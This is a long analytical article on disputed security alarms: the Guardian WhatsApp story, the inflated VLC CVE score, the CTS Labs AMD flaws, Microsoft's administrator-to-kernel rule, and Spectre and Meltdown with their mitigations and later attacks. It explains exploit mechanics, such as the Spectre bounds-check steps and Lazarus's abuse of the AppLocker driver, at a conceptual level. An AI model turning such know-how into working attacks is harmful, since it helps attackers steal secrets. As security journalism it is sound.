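On 20 January Zeynep Tufekci, a University of North Carolina professor who was writing a book on protest movements and the internet, published an open letter to the Guardian. About 40 security specialists signed it at first, and the number later passed 70. In the letter, reproduced as GI-Radar's *Dear Guardian Editors*, Tufekci compared the story to an article headlined "VACCINES KILL PEOPLE". Vaccines do very occasionally kill someone, but a reader who avoids them because of that headline is in more danger than before.

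Tufekci wrote that worried activists, journalists and ordinary users had told her people were switching to text messages and Facebook Messenger. Text messages have no end-to-end encryption, and Messenger did not have it by default in 2017. Someone who moved to text messages to avoid Boelter's attack would have exposed every message to the phone company and to any government that could compel it. The Guardian had recommended Signal, but Tufekci answered that Signal lost more messages than ordinary people would accept, that most of their contacts did not use it, and that in some countries having it on a phone could mark the owner as an activist.

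She gave no numbers and did not identify anyone who had been harmed, which is understandable when those people might be in danger. In her most specific example, Turkey's largest opposition newspaper ran the story alongside a statement from the head of the internet regulator portraying WhatsApp as unsafe. CyberScoop reported that people planning to join the Women's March in Washington received emails that cited the Guardian and told them to avoid WhatsApp.

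Paul Chadwick, the Guardian's readers' editor, handles complaints independently of its news desk. He published his review on 28 June, more than five months after the story, and Mayhew (2017), in *Guardian Readers' Editor says mistakes in WhatsApp security article might have put activists at risk*, quoted it at length. Chadwick confirmed that a Turkish official had used the article in an apparent attempt to put people off WhatsApp, and that it had confused some activists who were moving to WhatsApp from a less secure service. He wrote that "one case is one too many", though he could not tell whether such effects were widespread.

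This supports Tufekci's account of how the harm could happen, but is weak evidence of its scale. Ceglowski's claim that activists had put themselves at risk by moving to text messages goes further than the cases Chadwick confirmed. Still, the Guardian's warning could have been worth this risk only if it protected somebody, and the attack it described has no known victims.

Chadwick found mistakes at several stages of reporting and editing. The newspaper had not tested the claim with a suitable range of experts, and had responded poorly when dozens of experts objected. He had the article amended but refused to have it removed, because he thought WhatsApp's trade-off was a proper subject for journalism. A Guardian spokesperson accepted his findings, according to iMediaEthics' *Guardian's WhatsApp article 'flawed,' Guardian didn't properly respond to 70+ experts' criticism*.

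In 2023 Meta introduced a way to detect whether WhatsApp's server has given a user a false key. WhatsApp now keeps a directory of public keys to which it can only add entries, and it publishes a proof of each update so that outsiders can check that earlier entries have not been changed. A user's phone can then confirm that it received the same key for a contact as everyone else. This makes an interception easier to detect but does not prevent it. When Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 WhatsApp users in Germany about the feature, some felt less secure after running a successful check, apparently because they did not know what it was for.

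### A VLC bug fixed a year earlier

The VLC alarm started with a ticket on the public bug tracker of VideoLAN, which develops the player. A user called topsec(zhangwy) wrote that a malicious video file could let an attacker take control of a computer. The ticket had been open for about four weeks when the flaw appeared as CVE-2019-13615 on 16 July 2019, and NIST scored it 9.8 out of 10 in the US National Vulnerability Database.

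CERT-Bund, the German government's computer emergency team, then warned that "a remote, anonymous attacker" could use the flaw to run code, as Threatpost reported. WeLiveSecurity (2019) added that no patch existed and that an attack supposedly required no action by the user. Gizmodo's *You Might Want to Uninstall VLC. Immediately* credited CERT-Bund with the discovery, which made an unknown user's report look like a government finding. CERT-Bund later denied having discovered the flaw.

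VideoLAN's developers could not reproduce the problem on the current version, 3.0.7.1. They traced it to libebml, a separate library that VLC uses to read MKV video files. The library's developers had fixed the bug more than 16 months earlier, and VideoLAN had included the fixed library in its own releases since version 3.0.3. According to gHacks' *Confusion about a recently disclosed vulnerability in VLC Media Player*, the person who reported the bug had apparently used an older version of Ubuntu Linux that still supplied the faulty library.

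In an angry interview for The Daily Swig's *If you report a security issue, at least update your Linux distribution*, VideoLAN's president, Jean-Baptiste Kempf, complained that the person who reported the issue had never used VideoLAN's private address for security problems. VideoLAN also complained on Twitter, in a post reproduced in howto-source's *No, You Don't Need to Uninstall VLC* (2019), that MITRE never contacted it before publishing VLC flaws. But VideoLAN had contributed to the confusion, because its own tracker listed the fix as highest priority. A journalist who looked up the ticket would have found what seemed to be confirmation of the flaw.

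Kempf's advice to update Linux was also a little unfair. Softpedia noted that Ubuntu 18.04, a release with long-term support, still included the old library. *CVE-2019-13615* (2019), from Ubuntu's maker Canonical, lists fixed libraries for that release and for Ubuntu 16.04. Canonical gave the fix low priority because the bug would probably only crash the player. So the report did identify a bug that needed fixing, but it was in Ubuntu's copy of a library.

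### From 9.8 to 5.5

By 24 July the database had cut the score to 5.5, according to PC Gamer's *VideoLAN says VLC security flaw is fixed*. OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2019-13615* (2019) gives the ratings behind the new score. For a flaw like this, the version of CVSS used here adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for how much damage it does, then rounds the sum up to one decimal place. A score of 9.8 corresponds to the ratings in the middle column.

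| | First score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack takes place | Over a network | On the victim's machine |
| Whether the user must do something | No | Yes |
| Loss of secrecy | High | None |
| Unauthorised changes to data | High | None |
| Loss of service, such as a crash | High | High |
| Ease of attack | 3.89 | 1.83 |
| Damage | 5.87 | 3.60 |
| Total, rounded up | 9.8 | 5.5 |

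A malicious file counts as an attack on the victim's machine even if it arrives by email, because it does nothing until someone opens it. The damage rating fell because the bug made VLC read too much memory, as Heartbleed had done to servers, but VLC sent none of it to the attacker.

These corrections were unrelated to the outdated library, since the score of 9.8 was too high even for someone running an old copy of VLC. The mistake about which versions were affected required a separate correction, and NIST's *CVE-2019-13615* now describes a flaw in libebml before 1.3.6, as used in VLC before 3.0.3. CERT-Bund at first corrected only the severity, lowering its rating to "low" but still listing the current version as affected.

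There is no comparable evidence that the VLC story hurt anyone. People who uninstalled the player lost a convenient program and might have replaced it with something less safe, but nobody seems to have checked. For most users, the sensible response was to install the latest version, which would have protected them even if they didn't understand the dispute.

### The checks that would have worked

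Anyone who tried the malicious file on a fresh copy of VLC from VideoLAN's website would have discovered the mistake about versions. The person who reported the bug could have run this test before opening the ticket, and the organisations that publicised it could have run it or asked VideoLAN to. When nobody tests a report before passing it on, the developers have to do it, as the curl project has found with its own false reports. The inflated score was even easier to question, because heise online had noticed that the attack might need a specially made video file, which did not fit the claim that the user had to do nothing.

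The Guardian's reporter needed to show the technical details to independent cryptographers and ask what an attacker would have to control. Repeating Boelter's experiment would not have revealed the mistake, because the experiment worked. Asking WhatsApp was not enough, since a company with a secret backdoor would presumably deny it too. A few days before publication, the reporter contacted Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, but could not discuss the details, so the group gave her a general quote about transparency and surveillance law. Once the group could read the claim, it explained publicly why this was not a backdoor. Marlinspike said that nobody at the Guardian had asked him for comment.

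Such a check would probably have led to a different story rather than no story. EFF's criticism could have supported an article advising people at high risk to turn on notifications or consider Signal, and asking WhatsApp to offer stricter settings. Tufekci herself drafted a version that described a difficult attack on a few undelivered messages and told readers to switch to Signal only if doing so did not create other dangers for them.

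## The AMD processor flaws of 2018 and attacks that need administrator access

On 13 March 2018 CTS Labs, a small Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in chips from AMD, Intel's main rival in processors for personal computers. Unlike the organisations that spread the VLC alarm, CTS had paid another company to test its attacks before publishing, and they worked. People disagreed about how much the flaws mattered, because each attack required the attacker to be already running programs as administrator on the victim's computer.

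### One day's notice

CTS sent AMD its findings on 12 March and went public less than 24 hours later, although companies were usually given at least 90 days. *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice* (Cutress, 2018) noted that the campaign's web address dated from 22 February, that CTS had hired a public relations firm, and that some journalists seemed to have had the story in advance. The flaws came in four groups, named Ryzenfall, Masterkey, Fallout and Chimera, but had no CVE numbers. CTS warned that they could put lives at risk, and its chief executive, Ido Li On, called them "probably as bad as it gets in the world of security".

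The public report left out the technical details, which CTS gave only to AMD, Microsoft and a few other companies. CTS's finance chief, Yaron Luk-Zilberman, defended the short notice in an interview, *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs* (Cutress, 2018). He argued that vendors use a waiting period to prepare their own publicity and play down the problem. He also expected the repairs to take up to a year and thought customers should know about the risk before buying.

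That is a reasonable case for warning people before a patch exists, but customers could do little with this warning except avoid AMD's products, and outsiders could not check it. AMD confirmed the flaws eight days after receiving the report, so even a two-week delay would have let the public hear both sides at once. CTS later admitted that "there is no question we messed this one up", according to PC Gamer's *AMD downplays the severity of recent security allegations related to Ryzen*.

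### The bet against AMD's shares

CTS's report included a disclaimer that CTS might have "an economic interest", direct or indirect, in the share prices of the companies it wrote about. Within about an hour of publication, Viceroy Research released a 25-page "obituary" for AMD that valued its shares at $0.00 and predicted bankruptcy. Viceroy was a short seller, so it made money if the shares fell.

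Viceroy's founder, Fraser Perring, acknowledged the bet but denied any financial relationship with CTS. In Vice's *Can AMD Vulnerabilities Be Used to Game the Stock Market?*, he said that an anonymous tipster had sent him CTS's report the week before, which would mean the short seller had it before AMD did. But according to a Reuters story cited by SearchSecurity, Perring received it at about 4 p.m. on the day before publication, and he told SearchSecurity that he was not exactly sure when he got it. Luk-Zilberman said that Viceroy was not a client and that CTS had not sent it the research. Vice found no evidence that the two firms had worked together.

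Other details made people suspicious. Luk-Zilberman appeared in a 2018 regulatory listing as president of a New York hedge fund. When the interviewers asked what kind of customer had commissioned the research, Li On ended the call. Cutress also found the choice of target odd. CTS said it had begun with USB controllers made by the Taiwanese company ASMedia, which were in tens of millions of computers with Intel processors, yet its campaign was about AMD. These details make a financial motive plausible but do not establish who stood to profit.

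Anyone who bet that AMD's shares would collapse was wrong. The shares rose on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism*. Two days later they were at $11.40, about 1 percent below their pre-announcement price of $11.51. Adrian Sanabria of the security company Threatcare told Vice that he had seen little evidence that vulnerabilities move share prices much. Even Intel's shares, which fell 9 percent in a week after the far more serious Spectre and Meltdown flaws, had recovered two weeks later.

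Investors had traded on security flaws before. In 2016 the security company MedSec found vulnerabilities in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical and partnered with Muddy Waters, a hedge fund that bet against the manufacturer. A finder with money at stake has a reason to exaggerate a flaw and to avoid giving the vendor time to respond. But AMD had a share price to protect, so its assurances needed checking as much as CTS's warnings did.

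### What the flaws allowed

AMD builds a second, smaller processor, called the Secure Processor, into its chips. It manages encryption keys and other security functions, and has access to the lowest level of the computer. It runs its own firmware (software stored in the hardware), and ordinary antivirus programs cannot monitor what it does. Three of the four groups of flaws affected this processor. The fourth, Chimera, affected the chipset, which passes data between the main processor, the memory and other devices.

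| | Where the flaws were | What an attacker could do | Needed besides administrator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masterkey | The check that AMD has signed the Secure Processor's firmware | Replace the firmware with their own | An update to the BIOS, the software that starts the computer, and a restart |
| Ryzenfall | The Secure Processor's operating system, in Ryzen chips for PCs | Read or change protected memory, or run code on the Secure Processor | A driver signed by a vendor |
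| Fallout | The program that starts the Secure Processor, in EPYC chips for servers | Read or change protected memory | A driver signed by a vendor |
| Chimera | The chipset in Ryzen PCs | Run code in the chipset and attack devices connected through it | A driver signed by a vendor |

An attacker did not need physical access to the computer to exploit the flaws. But none of the flaws provided a way to break in, so the attacker first needed something else, such as a stolen administrator password.

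### AMD's reply and CTS's answer

AMD published its assessment on 20 March. AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, wrote in a statement reproduced in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018) that administrator access "effectively grants the user unrestricted access to the system". Someone with that access could already delete any file or change any setting, and had many other attacks to choose from.

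CTS-Labs called this "factually false". If administrators could already do everything, AMD would have had no reason to build the Secure Processor. One of its features encrypts the memory of virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. AMD's security architect explained in 2016 that the encryption was meant to stop a dishonest administrator at the cloud company from reading customers' data.

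CTS identified two things an intruder with administrator access would gain. First, the intruder could put malware in the Secure Processor or chipset, where it could survive erasing the disk and reinstalling Windows. A company that could not tell which machines were clean might have to throw some away. Second, the intruder could get around Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot reach. The intruder could then use those secrets to get into other computers in the company.

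AMD had also mentioned Credential Guard as one of the defences that would stop an intruder from becoming an administrator. Credential Guard protects the secrets stored on one machine, so that an intruder can't use them to become an administrator on a second. But an intruder who controlled the first machine could use the flaws CTS reported to remove that protection. CTS therefore had the better argument on the principle.

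AMD was closer to the truth about the urgency. Arrigo Triulzi, a researcher quoted in SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Under Fire Over Disclosure of AMD Chip Flaws*, called the report "over-hyped beyond belief". He argued that anyone able to install a malicious BIOS update and load unauthorised code already had complete control of the machine. He thought Chimera might be a problem, but only for government agencies. Li On conceded that the flaws would be of little use to an attacker who had only rented a virtual machine on an AMD server, and that few companies yet used AMD's chips in their office computers.

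### What the reviewers confirmed

CTS had given its exploits and instructions to Trail of Bits, an American security company, which charged a reported $16,000 to test them. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the code worked on the hardware its staff had tried. It also found "no immediate risk of exploitation" for most users, because building usable attack tools would take more effort than most attackers could manage. The company's chief executive, Dan Guido, responded to the complaint about administrator access in a Twitter message quoted by eWeek, writing that "all are flaws, not expected functionality". Trail of Bits had advised CTS to disclose the flaws through a coordinating body like CERT/CC.

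*Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018), an unpaid review by Check Point Research, reached a similar conclusion and confirmed two of the Ryzenfall flaws. One let an attacker read protected memory. The other let an attacker write a small amount of data, which they couldn't choose, to a protected address of their choice. Check Point called the publication "very irresponsible" and thought CTS's wording had misrepresented the danger, but still considered the flaws valid.

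Alex Ionescu, a Windows security specialist at CrowdStrike, also confirmed the findings. SecurityWeek's *AMD Chip Flaws Confirmed by More Researchers* quoted his warning that persistent malware and attackers with administrator access were real threats to shared cloud services.

The two sides also disagreed about the repairs. AMD promised updates within weeks, with no loss of speed. CTS predicted months, and thought Chimera might require new hardware because one of its backdoors was built into the chip. More than a month after its statement, AMD said it had sent computer makers patches for all the EPYC flaws, and for Chimera on every platform, within about 30 days of CTS's report. Overclock3D's *AMD ships CTS Labs vulnerability patches to ecosystem partners* quoted AMD as saying the patches were in final testing before public release. CTS complained to SearchSecurity that none had reached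 the public. AMD had found a way to deal with Chimera without replacing chips, but CTS was right that customers would wait longer than a few weeks.

### The airtight hatchway

AMD's defence relies on an old test in computer security, which compares what an attacker can do before and after the attack. If the attacker gains no new abilities, the report may describe a bug, but not a vulnerability.

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than 30 years, has long rejected reports on this ground. He calls the mistake being "on the other side of this airtight hatchway", a phrase from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (wiert.me, 2025) quotes the scene, in which a character has an escape plan that depends on being on the far side of a door that has just sealed behind him.

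Chen (2013), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, described a report that someone could create a file with a particular name in a particular folder on a Windows computer and force the next person who carried out a certain operation to restart the machine. The report was correct, and Chen said Microsoft would fix the problem. But only administrators could write to that folder, and an administrator can already shut down the computer. The delay was no advantage either, since an administrator can schedule a shutdown.

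In some reports, the starting access (what the attacker must already control) is hidden inside the demonstration. In another post with the same title, Chen (2024) examined a supposed flaw in a Windows component. The finder's code first requested total control over the program it was going to attack, and Windows granted it. The code then overwrote part of the program's memory to make the program run something else, which total control already allowed by easier means. The finder had also quietly switched off a protection that would have blocked the attack.

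These reports still take time to read and answer. Chen (2026) used the title again for a post about a report that an administrator could turn off security features by editing the settings that control them. After writing it, he realised that he had already published a post about the same mistake.

### Microsoft's rule for administrators

Microsoft (2018) published its criteria for repairing Windows flaws so that researchers would know what to expect. Microsoft intends to issue a security update if a flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it will normally only consider a repair for the next version of Windows.

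A security boundary in Windows separates programs or users with different levels of trust. One boundary protects the kernel, the core of the operating system, from programs without administrator rights. Microsoft does not promise to protect the kernel from administrators, because they can already turn off security features and uninstall updates. Microsoft wrote in a separate guide to rating flaws that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition".

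Gabriel Landau of the security company Elastic thinks this rule is too strict. In September 2022 he reported two flaws that together gave an administrator access to the kernel. Microsoft closed the case because the attack needed administrator rights, and more than 11 months later it had fixed neither flaw. Landau pointed out in *Forget vulnerable drivers* that Microsoft was meanwhile blocking faulty drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware, because attackers were using them to get from administrator to kernel. The flaws could also disable Microsoft's antivirus product, Windows Defender, but the Defender team contacted Landau only after he announced a talk about them. He concluded that the people who closed his report had probably not told the team about it.

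Landau published working attack tools to pressure Microsoft, and doing so also made them available to criminals. His complaint about inconsistency is fair, but Microsoft has a legitimate reason for its position. Promising to keep administrators out of the kernel would give customers false confidence as long as an administrator can get in by loading a faulty driver.

### How Lazarus used an administrator-to-kernel flaw

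Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, had attacked the kernel in this way for years. It gained administrator rights, installed a genuine driver with a known flaw, and used the flaw to interfere with security software. Defenders learned to watch for such drivers. In *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit*, Vojtěšek (2024) reported that the group had then switched to CVE-2024-21338, a previously unknown flaw in a driver that comes with Windows, so it no longer had to install a driver that might give it away.

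The driver belongs to AppLocker, which lets companies control which programs may run. One of the driver's commands accepted the address of a kernel function and called whatever was there. Lazarus gave it the address of a function that copies data, and used this to change the byte where Windows records whether a request comes from the kernel or an ordinary program. Windows then treated the group's program as part of the kernel and let it read and write kernel memory. The malware used this access to hide its activity, and tried to suspend three security products, including Microsoft Defender.

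Vojtěšek's employer, the antivirus company Avast, reported the flaw to Microsoft in August 2023 with a proof of concept. Microsoft patched it in February 2024.

CVE-2024-21338 is an imperfect counterexample to Microsoft's rule, because Windows accepted the faulty command from an account called "local service", which has fewer rights than an administrator. Lazarus already had high privileges and impersonated that account. Vojtěšek thought the flaw "may only barely meet" the criteria for a patch, so the patch does not show that Microsoft had changed its position on administrators.

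The case does expose a weakness in the airtight-hatchway argument, at least when people consider only what an attacker can do. Lazarus could already reach the kernel from an administrator account with a faulty driver. The new flaw let it do so with less chance of detection, which Vojtěšek believed was the group's main reason for using it. CTS's flaws offered a similar advantage, since malware in the Secure Processor would be hard to find and harder to remove. Chen's administrator with the troublesome file gained neither secrecy nor a lasting hold on the machine, so Chen's rejection stands even if those advantages count.

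The patch did not stop the attackers for long. Microsoft (2024) reported that by early June 2024, a North Korean group it calls Diamond Sleet was using the same malware with another Windows flaw. This flaw could be exploited from an ordinary user's account, and Microsoft patched it in August.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft added the rule about administrators and the kernel to its list of non-boundaries in January 2019, four months after first publishing the criteria, and had kept it in every revision as of May 2026. In October 2024, researchers at the security company SafeBreach argued that the rule left Windows open to malware that disables security controls, according to SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*.

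But Microsoft has increasingly promised to protect particular secrets from administrators. It separates the ordinary kernel from a smaller "secure kernel", which protects isolated areas of memory like the one Credential Guard uses. In October 2024 Microsoft added the secure kernel to its security boundaries and limited the exception for administrators to the ordinary kernel. In May 2026 it added a feature meant to stop even "an admin-level attacker" from copying encryption keys off the machine in readable form. A way to copy them would count as a vulnerability even if it required administrator access.

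## Spectre and Meltdown: what the repairs cost and whether anyone attacked

On 3 January 2018, ten weeks before CTS announced its AMD flaws, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two ways to read memory that a processor should protect. An attacker could use either by running an ordinary program on the victim's computer, without administrator access, and for one form of Spectre a script on a web page was enough. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, wrote that billions of devices contained vulnerable processors. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, called for an immediate repair "to prevent large-scale exploitation".

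Nearly nine years after Spectre and Meltdown were disclosed, no attack on a real victim has been publicly documented. The warnings may have overstated the danger, or the repairs, which slowed down many computers, may have prevented attacks. Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing.

### Working ahead on a guess

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. While it waits, it guesses what the program will do next, based on what the program did before, and starts on that work. Engineers call this speculative execution. A correct guess saves time, and after a wrong one the processor throws away the results and returns to the point where it guessed.

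However, data the processor fetched because of a wrong guess stays in the cache, a small memory that holds recently used data and is much faster than main memory. A program cannot look inside the cache, but it can time its reads, and a fast read means the data was already there. Before Spectre, people had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the processor discarded the results.

Kocher and colleagues showed how to steal a secret using two lines of code in the victim's program:

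```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Suppose that `array1` is a list of 16 numbers. The first line checks that x is a valid position in that list. The second line takes the number at position x, multiplies it by 256, and looks up the result in a much longer list, `array2`. The attacker can choose x, but the check should stop them from reading past the end of the first list. Suppose also that the secret is the letter K, which the computer stores elsewhere in the victim's memory as the number 75. The attack works like this:

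1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of x, so that the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker clears `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache. The processor will now have to wait for `array1_size` before it can finish the check.
3. The attacker supplies a value of x far beyond the end of the list. It equals the address of the secret minus the address where `array1` starts, so "position x" is now the secret.
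4. While it waits, the processor guesses that x is valid. It reads the secret, calculates 75 × 256 = 19,200, and fetches position 19,200 of `array2` into the cache.
5. The value of `array1_size` arrives. The processor finds that x was too large and discards its results, but position 19,200 stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times how long it takes to read positions 0, 256, 512 and so on, up to 65,280. Only position 19,200 is fast, and 19,200 ÷ 256 = 75.

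The multiplication spaces out the possible answers. The cache loads data in blocks of 64 or 128 bytes, so without this spacing, reading one position would also load its neighbours. The attacker then repeats the process for the next letter.

In another form of Spectre, usually called Spectre v2, the attacker makes the processor mispredict where the program will jump next. The processor then briefly runs a fragment of the victim's code that the attacker has picked because it leaks data. Most of the recent attacks use this form.

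Meltdown was simpler and did not depend on suitable code in the victim's program. Intel's processors would fetch data from the kernel before checking whether the program requesting it had permission to read it. The kernel's memory usually included a map of everything else in the computer's memory, so an attacker could read nearly all of it.

Meltdown was also much faster than Spectre. Lipp and colleagues read 503 kilobytes per second on a processor with a feature that let the attack avoid triggering errors, and 123 without using it. Kocher and colleagues' unoptimised Spectre code read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet. At those speeds, copying a gigabyte would take about half an hour with the fastest version of Meltdown and about 28 hours with Spectre. Meltdown also worked on servers rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean, though the researchers chose not to read other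 customers' memory.

### Repairing almost every computer

The discoverers had warned the industry before publishing their research, and the makers of Windows, Linux and Apple's OS X had repairs for Meltdown ready by the time it came out. The repairs were based on KAISER, a defence that researchers had designed against a different attack. KAISER hides nearly all of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, so the processor has no address to read from. The disadvantage is that the processor has to switch between two maps of memory every time a program asks the kernel to do something, such as write to a disk.

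Spectre had no single repair. Programmers had to find and change risky checks in their code. Chip makers issued updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. Software makers had to rebuild programs to avoid a common kind of jump. Browser makers gave web pages less precise clocks to make the timing harder, according to *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026). The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, links to notices from more than 30 companies, software projects and other organisations.

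*Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand et al., 2018) tested the repairs on a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) compared eight Intel and AMD processors from before and after the discovery. How much the repairs slowed a computer depended heavily on the kind of work it was doing.

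| Work | Slowdown | Year of study |
|---|---|---|
| Opening network connections | 15% to 21% | 2018 |
| Writing to a local disk, one byte at a time | About 50% | 2018 |
| Scientific computing and machine learning | 16% to 21% | 2018 |
| Frequent requests to the Linux kernel | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest | 2022 |
| JavaScript in the Firefox browser | 15% to 25% | 2022 |
| Work inside a virtual machine | No clear change (within 3%) | 2022 |
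| Heavy calculation with few requests to the kernel | Usually within 0.5% | 2022 |

The network and disk tests were deliberately close to the worst case, because few well-written programs open a connection to send a single byte. But Prout and colleagues pointed out that their laboratory ran a vast amount of unoptimised code.

A difference in method may explain some of the apparent conflict between the results for heavy calculation. Prout and colleagues traced most of the slowdown they measured to the new microcode, which reduced performance by 15 to 19 percent even with all the software repairs switched off. Behrens compared each computer with its repairs on and off, using settings in Linux and Firefox, which would miss any slowdown that the microcode caused all the time. The two studies also used different processors and programs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the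 difference in method.

Kernel requests were fast again on newer Intel processors because these no longer had Meltdown and some related flaws. Browsers did not benefit, because even the newest processors in the study still needed software protection against the attacks that matter most to browsers.

### Deciding how much protection to buy

Complete protection would have slowed computers down even more. One way to block some later relatives of Meltdown is to turn off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core work on two tasks at once. Linux leaves it on, even on vulnerable chips, because turning it off would slow them down too much. Linux also used to slow down Firefox and some other programs to protect them against a variant called Speculative Store Bypass, but it made this protection optional in January 2022. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Mitigating speculative execution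 attacks with ASI* (2022), described the cost of complete protection as "unacceptable" for companies that rent out virtual machines.

These decisions were based on a judgement that the remaining risk was small. In the first year, *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) had similarly concluded that the default repairs were probably enough for most users.

In 2025 Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu, removed Spectre protections from its version of Intel's Compute Runtime, software that lets programs use Intel graphics chips for general calculation. The change was expected to make such work up to 20 percent faster. Canonical's and Intel's security teams agreed that the Linux kernel already dealt with Spectre, so the extra protections no longer did enough to justify the lost speed. Intel was already distributing its own version without them.

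Canonical only had to ask what the second layer of protection would stop that the first would not. It did not have to assume that Spectre was harmless or would never be used. On an ordinary, up-to-date Ubuntu machine, the second layer probably stopped very little more, but it slowed the work of everyone who used the graphics chip for calculation. The same reasoning would not justify removing the kernel's own protections, and Canonical kept those.

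### The exploit files on VirusTotal

The first reports of Spectre and Meltdown malware came within a month. AV-Test, a company that tests antivirus products, listed almost 140 files related to the flaws. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, looked up some of them on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs. These files had names like MeltdownTest.exe, and their authors had not disguised the code, which criminals usually do. AV-Test itself thought most of the files were proofs of concept.

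Grooten doubted that much malware of this kind would ever appear, because reading memory does not let an attacker run programs or open stored files. He cited Heartbleed, which also exposed memory but which he said attackers had used little, if at all. That understated its use, since someone had stolen the Canadian taxpayers' numbers with it, but his prediction about Spectre and Meltdown has held up well so far.

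More serious files appeared on VirusTotal in February 2021. Voisin (2021), in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"*, analysed a Linux program that used Spectre to read a file that ordinary users cannot open. By default, it targeted the file holding users' password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack). The program prompted Linux to load this file into memory, searched for it there and copied it out. It succeeded within a couple of minutes on a vulnerable computer in Voisin's laboratory. No antivirus program on VirusTotal recognised it before he published his analysis.

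The files came from CANVAS, a commercial toolkit that companies use to test their own defences. Immunity, an American security company, had written the Spectre exploits for it in 2018. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* reported that people had been sharing pirated copies of CANVAS since at least October 2020. There was no evidence that anyone had used these Spectre exploits in an attack.

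Moritz Lipp, who helped discover both flaws, told SecurityWeek that the Linux exploit required an older version of Linux and a processor with a particular security feature disabled (*Should You Be Concerned About the Recently Leaked Spectre Exploits?*). In 2018, Linux's developers had apparently fixed the kernel code it relied on. Voisin thought the files showed that "serious players" had access to Spectre exploits, but said there were better ways to gain higher privileges on a Linux machine.

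No confirmed use against an unwilling victim had come to light by late 2026. Researchers, meanwhile, kept finding new ways around the repairs.

### What researchers have achieved since

In 2025 VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, examined whether such attacks mattered in practice. Its "L1TF Reloaded" attack combined two flaws that the industry had known about since January 2018. A complete Spectre attack needs code that reads a secret and then uses it to fetch something else, as in the two-line example. Programmers had looked for such code in the software that runs virtual machines, but they had left plenty of code that did only the first step, because it seemed fairly harmless by itself. VUSec used this code to bring secrets into the cache, then read them out with L1TF, a flaw in older Intel processors.

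The attacker only had to rent a virtual machine on the same physical processor as the victim. Within hours, VUSec could identify the other customers on a Google Cloud machine and their running programs, and steal a web server's cryptographic key. The attack depended on an older processor and on clouds that use KVM, a Linux system for running virtual machines, but it is still the best evidence that a determined attacker could have used these flaws for something valuable.

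In May 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich defeated a newer defence, which Intel had built into processors since 2018. It was meant to stop an ordinary program from influencing the guesses the processor makes for the kernel. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, 2025) described a timing error in this defence. The processor records past jumps with a short delay, so an attacker who switches to the kernel at the right moment can get a misleading entry recorded as the kernel's. The attacker needed to run a program on the machine. According to a summary of *Racing for Privilege* (Black Hat, 2025), a conference talk on the work, the team read the password file on a fully updated Ubuntu system. Rüegge put the speed at more than 5,000 bytes per second in a statement quoted on *Branch Privilege Injection* (Hacker News). Intel issued new microcode to fix the error.

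The attack that MIT researchers Trujillo and Yan published in August 2026 was far slower. *TONTOU* examines defences that clear the processor's record of past jumps just before the kernel uses it. On AMD's Zen 2 chips, only two instructions separate clearing the record from using it. But computers constantly pause to handle timers and other small tasks, and ordinary programs can set those timers, as MIT News explained. Trujillo and Yan timed a pause to fall between the two steps, then used the pause to mislead the processor again.

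Their program read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second, with about 92 percent accuracy. It found the password file in five of ten attempts, taking 18 minutes. The attack worked from start to finish only on Zen 2. The researchers also caused wrong guesses on two Intel processors but got no data from them, and their test on AMD's newer Zen 4 caused none, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. AMD's engineers had written a repair for Linux two months before publication. Intel said in *TONTOU* (2026) that it had "not observed a real-world end-to-end attack" on its processors and would not change its advice.

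Some coverage was less careful. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* called the repairs "ineffective" in its headline and said the method worked "reliably across Intel and AMD chips". An attack that finds its target half the time on one older generation of processors does not support that, although the researchers think a complete attack on Intel is possible.

Other teams published similar results in the same months. The Hacker News (2026, *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second*) reported that one team stole a login token from another customer's program on Cloudflare's servers at up to 12 bits per second. Cloudflare says it has since blocked the attack. SC Media (2026, *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips*) described attacks on a newer family of processors that leaked data at 338 bytes per second. In September, VUSec announced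 Branch Target Reuse, an attack on software that translates programs into machine code while they run (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). Underhill (2026, *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*) reported that it could obtain a Linux administrator's password hash in minutes.

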